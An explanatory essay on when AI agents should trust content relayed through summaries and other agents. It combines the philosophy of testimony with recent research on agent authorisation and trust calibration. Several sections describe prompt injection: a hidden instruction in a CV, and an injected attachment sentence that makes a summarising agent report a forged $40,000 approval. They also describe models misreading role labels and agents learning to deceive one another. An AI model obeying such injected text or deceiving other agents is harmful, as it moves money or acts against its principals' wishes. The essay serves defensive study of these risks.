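# When should an AI agent trust content relayed through intermediaries it cannot inspect?

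## What it means to receive content through an intermediary

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as sending messages, editing files, querying databases or moving money. Companies often run several agents together, with one acting on what another has written. The text an agent receives may have passed through summaries, memory stores and other agents, and the agent usually cannot inspect those earlier steps. How far should it believe the text, and when should it follow the instructions in it? Philosophers since David Hume and Thomas Reid have argued over when a listener may believe a speaker. Courts have rules about second-hand statements, and the law of agency determines when one person's word binds another. AI developers and security engineers now face the same problem in software.

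### The payment case

Suppose a company runs two agents in its finance department. A summarising agent goes through the department's email and writes short notes about anything that needs action. An accounts agent works from those notes and pays suppliers. One morning it receives a note that the finance director has approved a $40,000 payment to a supplier's new bank account. The accounts agent has a payment tool. It has no access to the director's mailbox, or to anything else the summarising agent read. Quite different events could lie behind the note:

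- The director wrote an email approving the payment to the new account, and the summarising agent reported it correctly.
- The director approved another invoice from the same supplier, and the summarising agent mixed up the two. Nobody meant any harm.
- The director approved the payment on condition that someone first ring the supplier to confirm the new account. The summarising agent kept the approval and dropped the condition.
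- A fraudster sent an email in the director's name, and the summarising agent accurately reported what it had read.
- A fraudster gained control over what the summarising agent writes. No approval, real or forged, ever existed.

An approval can also be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a paper on when services should check an agent's permissions, observes that agents often act on an approval they saw earlier. The director may have approved the payment at nine and withdrawn the approval at ten. Or the approval may not cover what the agent does, as when the director approved the sum but never saw the new account number. Common software doesn't catch this. The paper reports that LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, execute approved calls without rereading the approval.

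Each of these histories can produce the same note, word for word. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a very similar situation, in which a message says a $100 reimbursement was approved but the authoritative record shows no approval. The experiments pair two worlds that differ only in the hidden record and show the agent identical text in both, so its decision cannot track the truth and shows only how heavily it relies on the claim. The accounts agent is in the same position unless it can find evidence beyond the note.

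The list also shows why a good summariser would not be enough. The summarising agent can do its job equally well whether the approval is genuine or forged, so a long record of accurate summaries does not make forgery less likely. Someone comparing the note with the email might also pass the note as true despite the dropped condition, because the director did, in a sense, approve the payment.

### The parties and the chain

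A *principal* is a party whose instructions the agent should act on. The accounts agent's principals are the developer that trained its model, the company that deployed it, and the staff the company has authorised to direct it, including the finance director. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives a similar list: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. It also covers a case close to this one, in which a Claude model directs other copies of itself. The directing model is a principal for the copies, but what they send back to it counts as input to the conversation, not as instructions from a principal.

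The summarising agent is a *relay*, an intermediary that passes on content from elsewhere. A relay can be a person, another agent, a memory store or a search tool. The email's content may have passed through several relays before reaching the accounts agent, such as a filter that sorted the mail and a database that held the note overnight. Relays form an *opaque chain* when the receiving agent can examine neither how they work nor the earlier messages.

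The opacity remains even when both agents run on the same model. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), which studies how teams of agents handle protected data, describes the ordinary arrangement, in which each agent has its own model call and its own input, and agents exchange only explicit messages, stored records and handoffs. Two agents that share a model have the same habits of reading, but the accounts agent still has not seen the director's email.

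To tell the histories apart, the company would need *provenance*, the record of where content came from and what happened to it on the way. For this note, a full record would include the original email, the account that sent it, the time, and the fact that a model had condensed it. This would expose the dropped condition at once, and probably the mixed-up invoices too. It would help less if the fraudster had broken into the director's real email account, because the record would correctly show that the message came from there.

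### Believing the report and obeying the order

After reading the note, the accounts agent has to decide both whether the director approved the payment and whether it should now pay, as it would if the director had told it to directly.

Believing a relayed message and acting on it are separate decisions, though a yes to one often brings a yes to the other. The agent could be certain that the director approved the payment and still be right not to make it. Perhaps company rules require a second signature above $25,000, or the director has no say over changes to bank details. The agent can also act without believing. If the relayed request had been to hold all payments to new accounts until Friday, the accounts agent could sensibly hold them without settling whether the director had really asked, because a short delay would do little harm and the agent could have chosen it unprompted. Askell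 and colleagues give Claude similar advice. It should be wary of unverified text that claims a business's authority to loosen its behaviour, but it can be less wary when such text asks for more caution, since it would honour that request from an ordinary user anyway.

*Testimony* is one party's statement to another that something is true, taken as a reason to believe it. Its worth depends on whether the speaker knows the truth and is honest. A *directive* is an order or permission that gives its recipient a reason to act because of the issuer's standing. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, "a manager's fund transfer request is routine, a stranger's potentially catastrophic". The two requests may be worded identically.

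Relaying an instruction turns it into a statement of fact. When the director, who has the standing to order payments, writes "pay the supplier", the sentence is neither true nor false, and the recipient either complies or does not. When the summarising agent writes that the director approved the payment, it makes a statement that can be false. The summarising agent has no power to approve payments, so it can only report an approval. This holds even if it forwards the director's exact words, because an email that reads "pay the supplier" gives the accounts agent a reason to pay only if the director in fact wrote it.

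Set out in full, the reasoning that leads from the note to the payment runs as follows:

1. The note reports that the director approved the payment.
2. So the director approved the payment.
3. The director has authority to approve payments of this kind, and the approval covers this amount, this account and this moment.
4. The company has instructed the accounts agent to pay whatever the director has validly approved.
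5. So the accounts agent should pay.

Authority becomes relevant only in the later steps. An agent that goes from the report of an approval to the approval itself is inferring "p" from "S said that p". *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the survey of this debate in an online encyclopedia of philosophy, is largely about what entitles a listener to make that inference. The philosophical literature discusses strangers giving directions and friends reporting sports results, but it also applies to a payment system, because every relayed order contains a factual claim that somebody gave the order. An agent that wrongly accepts this claim will believe it is obeying its principal when nobody gave the order.

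Zhu and colleagues, who approach the subject from an engineering perspective, distinguish the right to deliver a message, the right to authorise an action and the ability to request it from a tool. They note that an agent may have any of these without the others. They also distinguish authorisation from truth. If company policy accepts the signatures of any two of three officers, and a fraudster controls two of them, the proof of approval is valid but the claim it supports may still be false. In the payment case, even a genuine approval can be based on a mistake, because the director may have believed a forged letter about the supplier's new account.

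A *defeater* is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have, including a belief based on testimony. The accounts agent would have a defeater for the claim if the calendar showed that the director was under anaesthetic when the email was supposedly sent. It would have one for the source if the summarising agent had dropped a condition from another note last week. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the hospital had postponed the operation, the calendar entry would no longer be a reason for doubt.

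Some philosophers would object that a summarising agent cannot testify at all. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that several scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions of the human kind. They set the dispute aside on the ground that what matters for safety is how such systems affect people and other agents, and they point to theories on which a source can yield justified beliefs merely by tracking the truth reliably. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires an intention to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. The hearer's sense therefore doesn't require the agent to intend to inform,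 though a sceptic may still question whether a program performs acts of communication. Saying that the accounts agent "believes" the approval can likewise mean only that it treats the approval as settled when it chooses what to do next.

### Why the text cannot prove where it came from

A person who doubted the note could phone the director and recognise the voice, or walk down the corridor and ask. A language model has only its input, which is one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, describes how that sequence is built. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role that names its source: OpenAI itself (the "system" role), the developer of the application, the user, the model, or a tool. Software then converts the messages into the tokens that the model processes.

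The role labels carry information because the application sets them, not the model. But a label covers only the last step in the content's delivery. If the note reaches the accounts agent as the output of a tool, the label shows that a tool returned it. Any information about earlier steps, including the director's name, is part of the content, and anyone who can influence the content can write a name there. The labels themselves depend on whoever runs the application. OpenAI, for example, lets developers submit messages in the model's own role that the model never produced. A line in the note such as "signature verified" is also part of the content, so it can be faked as easily as the name. A digital signature can be good evidence of origin, but only when a program checks the signature itself. In the design by Zhu and colleagues, the payment tool does this check, so the result doesn't depend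 on how the model reads a sentence about the signature.

Evidence also suggests that models make poor use of the labels they get. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. For one model, the classifier gave text written in the style of a user a 99.7 per cent probability of being user text when it had a user label, and still 87.6 per cent when it had a tool label. Because style outweighed the label, a note written in the style of a finance director may gain some of a finance director's authority with the model, whatever its label.

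*Prompt injection* exploits this weakness: someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts against its principals' wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system complies. The attack is indirect because the candidate never had access to the system. SQL injection is an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Database engineers can prevent it completely by passing the text in a form that the database will never execute. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt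 injection may never be completely preventable.

In the payment case, the injected sentence might be in an attachment to the supplier's email, telling the summarising agent to report the payment as approved. The accounts agent would never receive that sentence, only a note in the summarising agent's usual style that reports the payment as approved. Because the summarising agent has turned the instruction into a factual claim, a defence that looks only for commands in the accounts agent's input would find nothing.

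### Four views

On the default trust view, the accounts agent may believe the note without supporting evidence unless it has a reason for doubt. On the earned trust view, the agent needs positive grounds for thinking that the summarising agent and every relay behind it are reliable. A third view, about obedience, holds that a relayed order is only a report of an order, which the agent should weigh as information whatever it tells the agent to do. Developers' rules for their models and the law of agency share this view in part. A fourth view, from computer security, takes the decision away from the model by having the payment tool block any payment that lacks an approval the tool can check.

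A company could combine several of these. It could let the accounts agent believe the note by default, forbid it to treat the note as an order, and still make the payment tool require a signed approval. Default trust and earned trust are harder to combine, because a relay with no track record and no known faults qualifies for default trust but not for earned trust.

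## The view that relayed content deserves trust unless something counts against it

*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) introduces the default trust view with an example. A stranger says that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. Most people would believe her, though they know nothing about her honesty. On the default trust view, believing her is reasonable unless something counts against it.

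The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave this view its classic form in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764). *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* starts from the passage where Reid describes "two principles that tally with each other", both implanted by God. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth and to use words to convey what one really thinks. Reid thought it strong even in great liars, who tell the truth far more often than they lie. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what other people say.

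Reid also argued that credulity does not come from experience. If people learned to trust speakers by finding them reliable, small children would trust least, because they have checked nothing, and trust would grow with age. In fact, children believe almost anything they are told and learn to be more cautious as they grow up.

The two principles depend on each other. Listeners don't have to prove that speakers tend to tell the truth before believing them, but if speakers had no such tendency, credulity would lead everyone astray. A summarising agent has no natural tendency to tell the truth. Its developer may have trained it to report accurately, but that accuracy is a property of a product, and a buyer can reasonably ask for evidence of it.

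### Checking testimony without relying on testimony

C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992) that nobody could meet a general demand for evidence that testimony is reliable. He was arguing against David Hume, who held that people believe reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Coady objected that if "people" means humanity as a whole, the argument is circular, because each person knows of humanity's findings only through testimony. If it means each person individually, hardly anyone has checked enough reports. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes him pointing out that most people have never made the observations behind common knowledge such as the great distance of the stars.

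Coady added a thought experiment about Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. A visitor trying to learn their language would have to match their words to their surroundings, but would find no correlation between the two. The visitor could not even establish that the Martians were making reports. Coady concluded that a practice of testimony can't exist unless much of it is true.

The accounts agent faces a small version of the circle. It could compare the note with the payments ledger, the supplier database and the director's calendar, but people or programs wrote those entries too. Still, testing a single relay is much easier than testing testimony as a whole. The company could check a hundred of the summarising agent's notes against the original emails and count the mismatches, whereas testimony in general has no separate set of originals to check it against. Coady's argument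 is a good defence of the general practice of believing people, but it gives much less support to leaving one piece of software untested.

### Burge's Acceptance Principle

The American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to show why default trust is rational, in a 1993 paper called "Content Preservation". He relied on a notion of *entitlement*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains as a right to believe that does not consist in having reasons. People are entitled to rely on their eyesight and memory even if they could not begin to justify doing so. Burge's Acceptance Principle extends this to other people's words: a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true, provided it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against it. On Graham's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly like this:

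1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes a being with beliefs and intentions that it forms for reasons.
2. A rational source has capacities such as perception, memory and reasoning, which in normal conditions give it mostly true beliefs and let it correct its mistakes.
3. A rational source will not normally assert things on which it is incompetent, or things it believes to be false.
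4. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to.

The argument is weakest on sincerity, since lying is often in a speaker's interest. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth whatever the reasoner's personal interests. A successful liar may be acting shrewdly, but the lie still goes against that function. The hearer may presume that the speaker's reason is working as it should unless something suggests that the speaker has a special interest in deceiving.

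Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but doubts that Burge has derived it from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger detector may raise more false alarms than true ones and still keep rabbits alive. Reason might likewise have the function of presenting truth but do so only some of the time. Graham also points out that much of what people tell one another comes from perception, and Burge later gave up the claim that perception must be reliable in normal conditions. Even if reason serves truth in a person's own thinking, it doesn't follow that it does so in what the person tells others.

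This matters for relays because Burge's argument, if it works, covers every rational source. Graham remarks that a Martian would do as well as a human. If the principle holds only because of contingent facts about human social life, somebody has to show that similar facts hold for software. Language models also cast doubt on the argument's first step, because they produce huge numbers of intelligible sentences and philosophers dispute whether they have beliefs or intentions. The accounts agent could infer that some rational being is behind the note, but that being might be the fraudster.

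A hearer can also have Burge's entitlement and still be deceived. Graham explains that someone who has unknowingly come to live among habitual liars remains entitled to believe them, because entitlement requires reliability in normal conditions, not in the hearer's actual conditions. The accounts agent could therefore be entitled to believe one forged approval after another, and the company would lose its money even though the agent had not reasoned badly.

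### Communication as a kind of memory

The title "Content Preservation" refers to a comparison with memory. Someone working through a long proof relies at line 40 on a result from line 3 without proving it again. Memory preserves both the result and whatever support it had. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, describes how Burge applied this to conversation. In Burge's view, when all goes well, the speaker's support for a belief passes to the hearer with the belief, and that support becomes neither stronger nor weaker.

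The hearer then has the speaker's support as well as an entitlement of their own. Malmgren (2013) points out in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* that, on Burge's account, the hearer can have this entitlement even if the speaker has no support. A vivid hallucination of someone speaking could be enough. But for the hearer to *know*, someone earlier in the chain must know, and must have learned it in some way other than by being told.

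Burge also made the stronger claim that hearing the words merely triggers understanding, much as a diagram helps a student grasp a theorem, and is no part of the reason for belief. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, replied with an example in which Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben learns that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his justification, whereas a student who learns that the diagram was imaginary still has the proof. Ben's reason for belief therefore includes the fact that Mary said it. By 2011, according to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge had withdrawn his claim and accepted that belief based on testimony always rests partly on experience. If the fact that a particular person said something is part of the reason to believe it, a relay that passes on the claim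 without identifying the speaker drops part of the support.

The memory comparison suits some relays better than others. A purely preservative process, in Burge's sense, adds no subject matter. A database that returns the director's email word for word comes close to that. A summarising agent writes a new sentence, and if it has mixed up two invoices, that sentence is about an invoice the email never mentioned. An accounts agent that sees only the result can't tell whether the relay preserved the email's content.

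### Whether the relay has to know

On the *transmission view*, testimony passes knowledge from speaker to hearer, so a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge. Jennifer Lackey devised two well-known cases against this view.

In one, a teacher named Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds but conscientiously teaches it from the approved books. Her pupils believe her and seem to come away knowing that humans evolved from earlier species. Stella does not know this, because she does not believe it. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* reports the objection that the case does not refute the transmission view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* give an amended version of the view that survives the case. It requires only that the person at the start of the chain know, and know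 by some means other than testimony, as the biologists behind Stella's books do.

The other case is harder to accommodate because the speaker, Bertha, is the start of the chain, so there is no earlier knower to appeal to. A head injury has made her lie, in a fixed pattern, about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon then alters her perception so that her errors cancel out her lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, meaning to deceive, says she saw a deer. Her neighbour knows none of this but can rely on what she says. Lackey concluded that hearers learn from speakers' statements, and that what matters is whether the statements are reliable, whatever the speaker believes.

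A defender of transmission could answer that the neighbour is really using Bertha as an instrument with two faults that happen to offset each other. But this concedes that people can learn from spoken sentences in a way that doesn't depend on the speaker's knowledge. Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, instead weakens the requirement to a basic epistemic achievement somewhere in the chain, meaning a success in making cognitive contact with reality that may fall short of knowledge.

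Suppose the summarising agent has no beliefs. If every speaker in a chain had to know what they passed on, the accounts agent could never learn anything from a note, even one that reported the director's email perfectly. Stella's pupils are a good reason to reject that rule. Under the amended rule, the accounts agent can learn of the approval because the director knows about it, even though the summarising agent doesn't. If a fraudster wrote the email, there was no approval to know about. Lackey's account depends on whether the notes themselves are reliable, so it would also let the accounts agent learn from a statement that no human knew to be true, such as a model's own reliable finding that two invoices are duplicates.

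These accounts specify what must be true for the agent to know something, but they don't give the agent a way to find out whether it knows.

### Whether a machine can testify

One objection is that a summarising agent cannot testify because it lacks communicative intentions. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds two further expectations behind this objection. A testifier is expected to be an agent responsible for what it says, and to be something people can trust rather than merely rely on. Sanford Goldberg observed that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas a machine can only disappoint. Even Lackey, whose notion of hearer testimony seems to leave room for machines, wrote that testimonial beliefs come from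 persons.

Freiman agrees that machines lack these human qualities and proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*. To qualify, the output must state a proposition or allow the listener to infer one. An AI must have generated it, and an algorithm must have delivered it with no other human directly involved. It must also strike the listener much as a person's testimony would. A recorded station announcement does not qualify, because no AI composed it. A text from Freiman's brother that a phone reads aloud does not qualify either, because it is the brother's testimony.

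The payment note is hard to classify under this scheme. If the summarising agent forwarded the director's email unchanged, it would play the same role as the phone, and the testimony would be the director's. When it condenses the email, an AI writes the sentence but a person supplies the content. Freiman's definition also covers only humans who gain knowledge from machines, not one agent reading another's notes.

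In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Bell (2026) doubts that the new category of AI-testimony helps much, because someone who has classified an output that way still has to work out when to rely on it. The definition may also exclude cases that matter. For example, a student might generate several essays with language models and submit the best one to a professor, who recognises it as a model's work but still learns something from it. The essay may not count as AI-testimony because the student chose it. Bell instead proposes reasoning about an AI *as if* it were a human testifier, unless the two differ in a way that affects the question at hand.

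This works well for some questions, such as Bell's example of choosing between two AI systems in an unfamiliar field, where track record and signs of bias matter just as they do with human experts. It is less promising for default trust. Bell's list of differences between people and AI systems includes sincerity, exposure to the consequences of one's decisions, and the possibility of hacking. Reid and Burge both base default trust on the sincerity of speakers, and hacking is one way the payment note could be false. By Bell's own test, then, extending default trust from people to machines without further argument would be risky.

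If machines cannot testify, the director still can, and the accounts agent may believe the director by default once it has grounds for thinking that the words are the director's. But it would have to treat the relay as an instrument. Christensen and Kornblith compare being told the time with reading it off a clock, and find that people don't reason from premises about reliability in either case, so ready acceptance is not unique to testimony. But people who read clocks have a lifetime of experience with them, and nobody has that much experience with a newly installed summarising agent.

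We might instead trust the people responsible for the machine, who Freiman thinks are also responsible for its output. The company chose the summarising agent and told the accounts agent to work from its notes, which is a respectable reason to rely on the notes. But it is also a positive ground for trust, so someone who appeals to it has moved some way towards the earned trust view.

### Delegation and the charge of gullibility

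The practical case for default trust is that an agent that refused to act on anything it had not verified would complete very little. The company installed a summarising agent so that nobody would have to read all the email. If that agent produces 200 notes a day and the director needs three minutes to confirm each one, confirming them all would take ten hours, and the accounts agent would have handed back more work than it took on. The confirmations would also arrive as messages, perhaps through the same relays.

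This is a strong argument against checking everything, but few people propose that. A company could test the summarising agent thoroughly once, then check a sample of its notes and let most through unchecked. The accounts agent would work almost as fast, and its trust would rest on evidence. The need to get work done is also not evidence that a given note is true. At most, it makes acting on unchecked notes worth the occasional error, which is plausible for a $40 invoice but much less so for a $40,000 payment to a new account.

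Critics such as Elizabeth Fricker object that default trust licenses gullibility. Defenders reply that people who trust by default still reject reports they have reason to doubt. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes people as following a standing rule to accept what others assert, which experience teaches them to override. Because they learn different grounds for overriding it, they may respond differently to the same report. An experienced adult who follows this rule may reject as many false reports as a sceptic would, without needing a reason to accept each report they believe.

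How well the accounts agent's filter works depends on which overrides it has and what information reaches it. A simple and effective override would stop payment after any change of bank details until someone had rung the supplier on a known number. That call could expose a forged email and would also satisfy a condition that the summary had dropped. A clerk reading the fraudster's email might also notice a misspelt name or a wrong letter in the sender's address, but the summarising agent loses these warning signs when it reduces the email to a tidy sentence. Reid's adults also grew cautious by being deceived, whereas an agent with a fixed model and fixed instructions will fall for the same trick the next day unless somebody adds a rule or a record of what happened.

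## The view that every link needs its own grounds for trust

On the earned trust view, an AI agent is justified in believing the summarising agent's note only if it has a positive reason to trust that agent. Having no reason to doubt it is not enough. The view goes back to David Hume, who treated a witness's word as evidence like any other.

### Hume on witnesses

A statement does not guarantee its own truth. Hume argued in his 1748 essay *Of Miracles* that people have learned from experience that reports usually match the facts, and why. Most people remember fairly well, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel "shame, when detected in a falsehood". Hume thought that if experience had not revealed these qualities, nobody would have the least confidence in what others say.

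It follows that some reports deserve more belief than others. A hundred favourable cases against fifty unfavourable ones leave a person in doubt, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. The cases must also be of the right kind. Hume says that in country towns, neighbours spread rumours of a marriage once two young people have met twice, and that sensible people ignore such rumours until they have better evidence. He also gives less weight to witnesses who contradict each other or have an interest in what they affirm, and to reports of unusual events.

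The payment note does badly by some of these standards. New bank details are unusual, and a forger would have an obvious motive to fake them. Hume's reasons for trusting people also fit the summarising agent poorly, since software feels no shame when caught in an error. But his method still works, because the company can count how often notes of this kind have been accurate.

### Fricker's answer to the charge of circularity

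Coady objected that nobody could check testimony in general without relying on more testimony. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees but argues that such a check is unnecessary. A *global reduction* would show from independent evidence that most testimony is true. Fricker thinks this is hopeless, because children acquire language and much of their picture of the world by trusting adults. A *local reduction* requires only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. The hearer may use anything she already knows, including what other people have told her, as long as she doesn't take the speaker's own word for it. The supplier database is therefore a fair check on the summarising agent.

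A defender of default trust can answer that what the hearer already knows still rests on unearned trust. Fricker accepts this but denies that anyone has to justify all their beliefs at once. She demands evidence because adults know from common sense that lies and honest mistakes are fairly frequent. Someone who knows that many statements are false cannot reasonably infer that a statement is true merely because somebody made it.

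Fricker defines trustworthiness for a single utterance. A speaker is trustworthy in stating that p if she is sincere and competent, where competence means that if she sincerely asserted p, p would be true. The hearer must monitor her, which only requires staying alert to signs of dishonesty or error. The hearer may presume sincerity until something suggests otherwise, and may presume competence on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. So Fricker and the defenders of default trust will often agree about whether to believe such everyday statements, but not about whether to believe a relayed approval of new bank details, for which Fricker requires that specific knowledge.

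*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) draws on the psychology of deception to argue that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust. On this argument, Fricker is right that hearers need grounds but too optimistic about how often they have them. Michaelian does not conclude that testimony never yields knowledge, because research on how people uncover lies outside the laboratory is more encouraging. An agent reading a one-sentence summary has even less to monitor than a person in conversation, since it can't see the speaker's face or hear their voice and hesitations, so most of its evidence about the relay will have to come from outside the summary.

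Fricker considers a speaker's track record a weaker ground for trust than an understanding of why the speaker says what she says. She cites Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food from the person who had always fed it, until that person killed it. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the summarising agent never receives the sender's full address can predict that it will miss forgeries, even if its last thousand notes were correct.

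### Grounds for a whole chain

Even if all of those thousand notes matched the emails, a fraudster may have written some of the emails, or the mail filter may have altered them. By Fricker's definition of competence, the summarising agent may be competent to report that an email in the director's name approves the payment, because it would not say so without such an email. But it is competent to report that the director approved the payment only if it would not have said so had the email been forged.

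To find out, the company would have to test the agent's judgement of its sources separately from its skill at summarising. It could mix forged emails with genuine ones, then count how many forgeries the agent reported as approvals and how many genuine approvals it held back. It would need both counts because an agent that rejected every email would catch every forgery but also hold back every genuine approval. The company would also need to know what evidence the agent had, such as the sender's address or the mail server's authentication result. It would have to ask the same questions about any earlier relay that selects or vouches for content.

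The company could get evidence about the whole chain more easily by asking the director each month which payments he or she had approved and comparing the answers with the notes. This would test all the relays together without anyone having to inspect them. But the comparison wouldn't show which relay caused an error, and a hidden change to any of them could make the old results misleading. Even so, earned trust doesn't strictly require a separate record for each link, as long as the evidence covers them all.

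Many systems have neither kind of evidence. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points to ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which teams of agents write software and one agent's output becomes the next agent's input with little checking of its meaning.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a way to establish trust in chains of delegated work. If agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, A usually has no contract with C and may be unable to observe it. Under the proposal, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A checks B's own work and also needs grounds for trusting B's checks. An independent body could supply those grounds by certifying B's monitoring. A then has to trust the certifier, but this is still progress because a certifier that serves thousands of agents can build up a public record, whereas C may be a supplier that B would rather not name.

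### What would make an AI agent trustworthy

Marchal and colleagues at Google propose that, to justify trust, an AI agent that gathers and passes on knowledge should be demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test, and behave by the standards of a good human informant.

Marchal and colleagues think a competent agent needs much more than factual recall. They want agreed minimum standards for each field before deployment, with experts supervising the tests. An agent should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should also keep its knowledge up to date and revise whatever depends on a fact that has changed. For example, an agent that learns of a new pope should revise what it says about the church's positions. It should also be able to judge other agents. Most current evaluations check whether an answer agrees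 with the documents the agent retrieved. Marchal and colleagues would also test whether the agent can review the "epistemic supply chain" behind a claim, including chains that contain a malicious agent. If the agent finds a broken chain of signatures, it should refuse the content, flag it or warn the user.

They also ask that an agent make its conclusions falsifiable by presenting them in a form that lets others prove them wrong. On request, it should state its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. A summarising agent built this way might add to its note that the approval depends on a phone call and that it has not verified the sender. But Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes out often doesn't match the process that produced its answer.

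The virtues they list are truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise beliefs, all defined by behaviour. They worry that agents working together may learn that they benefit from deceiving each other, and suggest penalising an agent during training when it reaches its goal by misleading a person or another agent.

Human experts owe some of their credibility to institutions such as peer review, and Marchal and colleagues want equivalents for agents. Each agent would carry a cryptographically secured credential with details such as its owner, model version and main training data. When one agent queried another, they would log the exchange in a standard format, and the second agent would sign its reply and briefly explain how it had produced it. A third agent could use the logs to settle disagreements. Public stakeholders would decide how much error is acceptable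 before agents work autonomously in fields such as medicine and law. Marchal and colleagues also propose public logs of significant model updates and a way to retract outputs that prove false. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of human-vetted material against which people and agents could check claims.

Marchal and colleagues propose this framework as a goal and report no trial of it. They note that signed records show who produced something but not whether it is true, and that the system would have gaps if major developers did not take part. People could also cite a missing label to cast doubt on genuine content. In addition, an agent's description of its own process is more testimony from the same agent. If the accounts agent doubts the summarising agent, the summarising agent's signed statement that it weighed its sources carefully won't help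 much unless somebody has compared such statements with what that agent does.

### How well agents use a track record

Some models adjust their trust to experience. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had three copies of a model play an escape game with a scripted teammate. Each player knew the answer to one puzzle and could pay a coin to check another player. A player who submitted a wrong password died, but if nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated a player at random. Chen compared how often each model checked with and without memory of earlier games. With a teammate who was always right, memory reduced Claude Opus 4.6's checks from 4.9 per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1's from 2.8 to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7. It had the worst score in every scenario where the teammate sometimes failed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.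 That penalty is a rule of the game, however, and a company can often delay a payment for an hour without losing anything.

The models' trust depended on more than the number of successes and failures, which is all that Hume's arithmetic counts. The two Claude models stayed suspicious longer after two consecutive failures than after two failures far apart, even though the spread-out schedule included a more recent failure. This could be sensible, because consecutive failures may point to a persistent fault.

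*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests how well models decide when a check is worth its cost. It uses 324 scenarios with three decisions each and calculates the best choice at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios. Some other models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to run an initial test of a partner in 29 of 32 scenarios where the test cost more than it was worth. In one of these scenarios, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models chose to run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake, skipping 8 of 42 worthwhile tests.

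An agent can use the same calculation to decide what to check, so requiring trust to be earned need not mean checking everything. If one in 500 notes about new bank accounts is false, a $40,000 payment carries an expected loss of $80, and a $5 phone call that would expose the error is worth making. At the same error rate, the expected loss on a $40 invoice is eight cents, far less than the call costs. Fricker likewise says that when a lot depends on a statement, people are less ready to accept it without checking credentials.

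### New models and rare cases

Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind the summarising agent. The thousand correct notes came from the old model, so someone who strictly believes trust must be earned would have to stop using the agent until the new model had a record, which it can't build without being used. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) observes that simple technical agents often have to start with a 50-50 guess about trustworthiness and adjust it later. That gives the calculation a starting point, but the guess reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't justify paying anyone $40,000.

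Some of the old evidence may still apply after the change. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a partner can do a job of one kind, then one of another kind, then a second job of the first kind. After the first job, a software change alters the partner's performance on the first kind only. The decision about the third job therefore depends on how informative the first result still is, and the middle job provides no evidence either way. In the payment case, a new summarising model would leave the mail filter's record intact. But the accounts agent can use that record only if it learns what has changed, which is a good reason to put the model version in a credential. For the same reason, Chen limits the findings about each model to the dated version tested.

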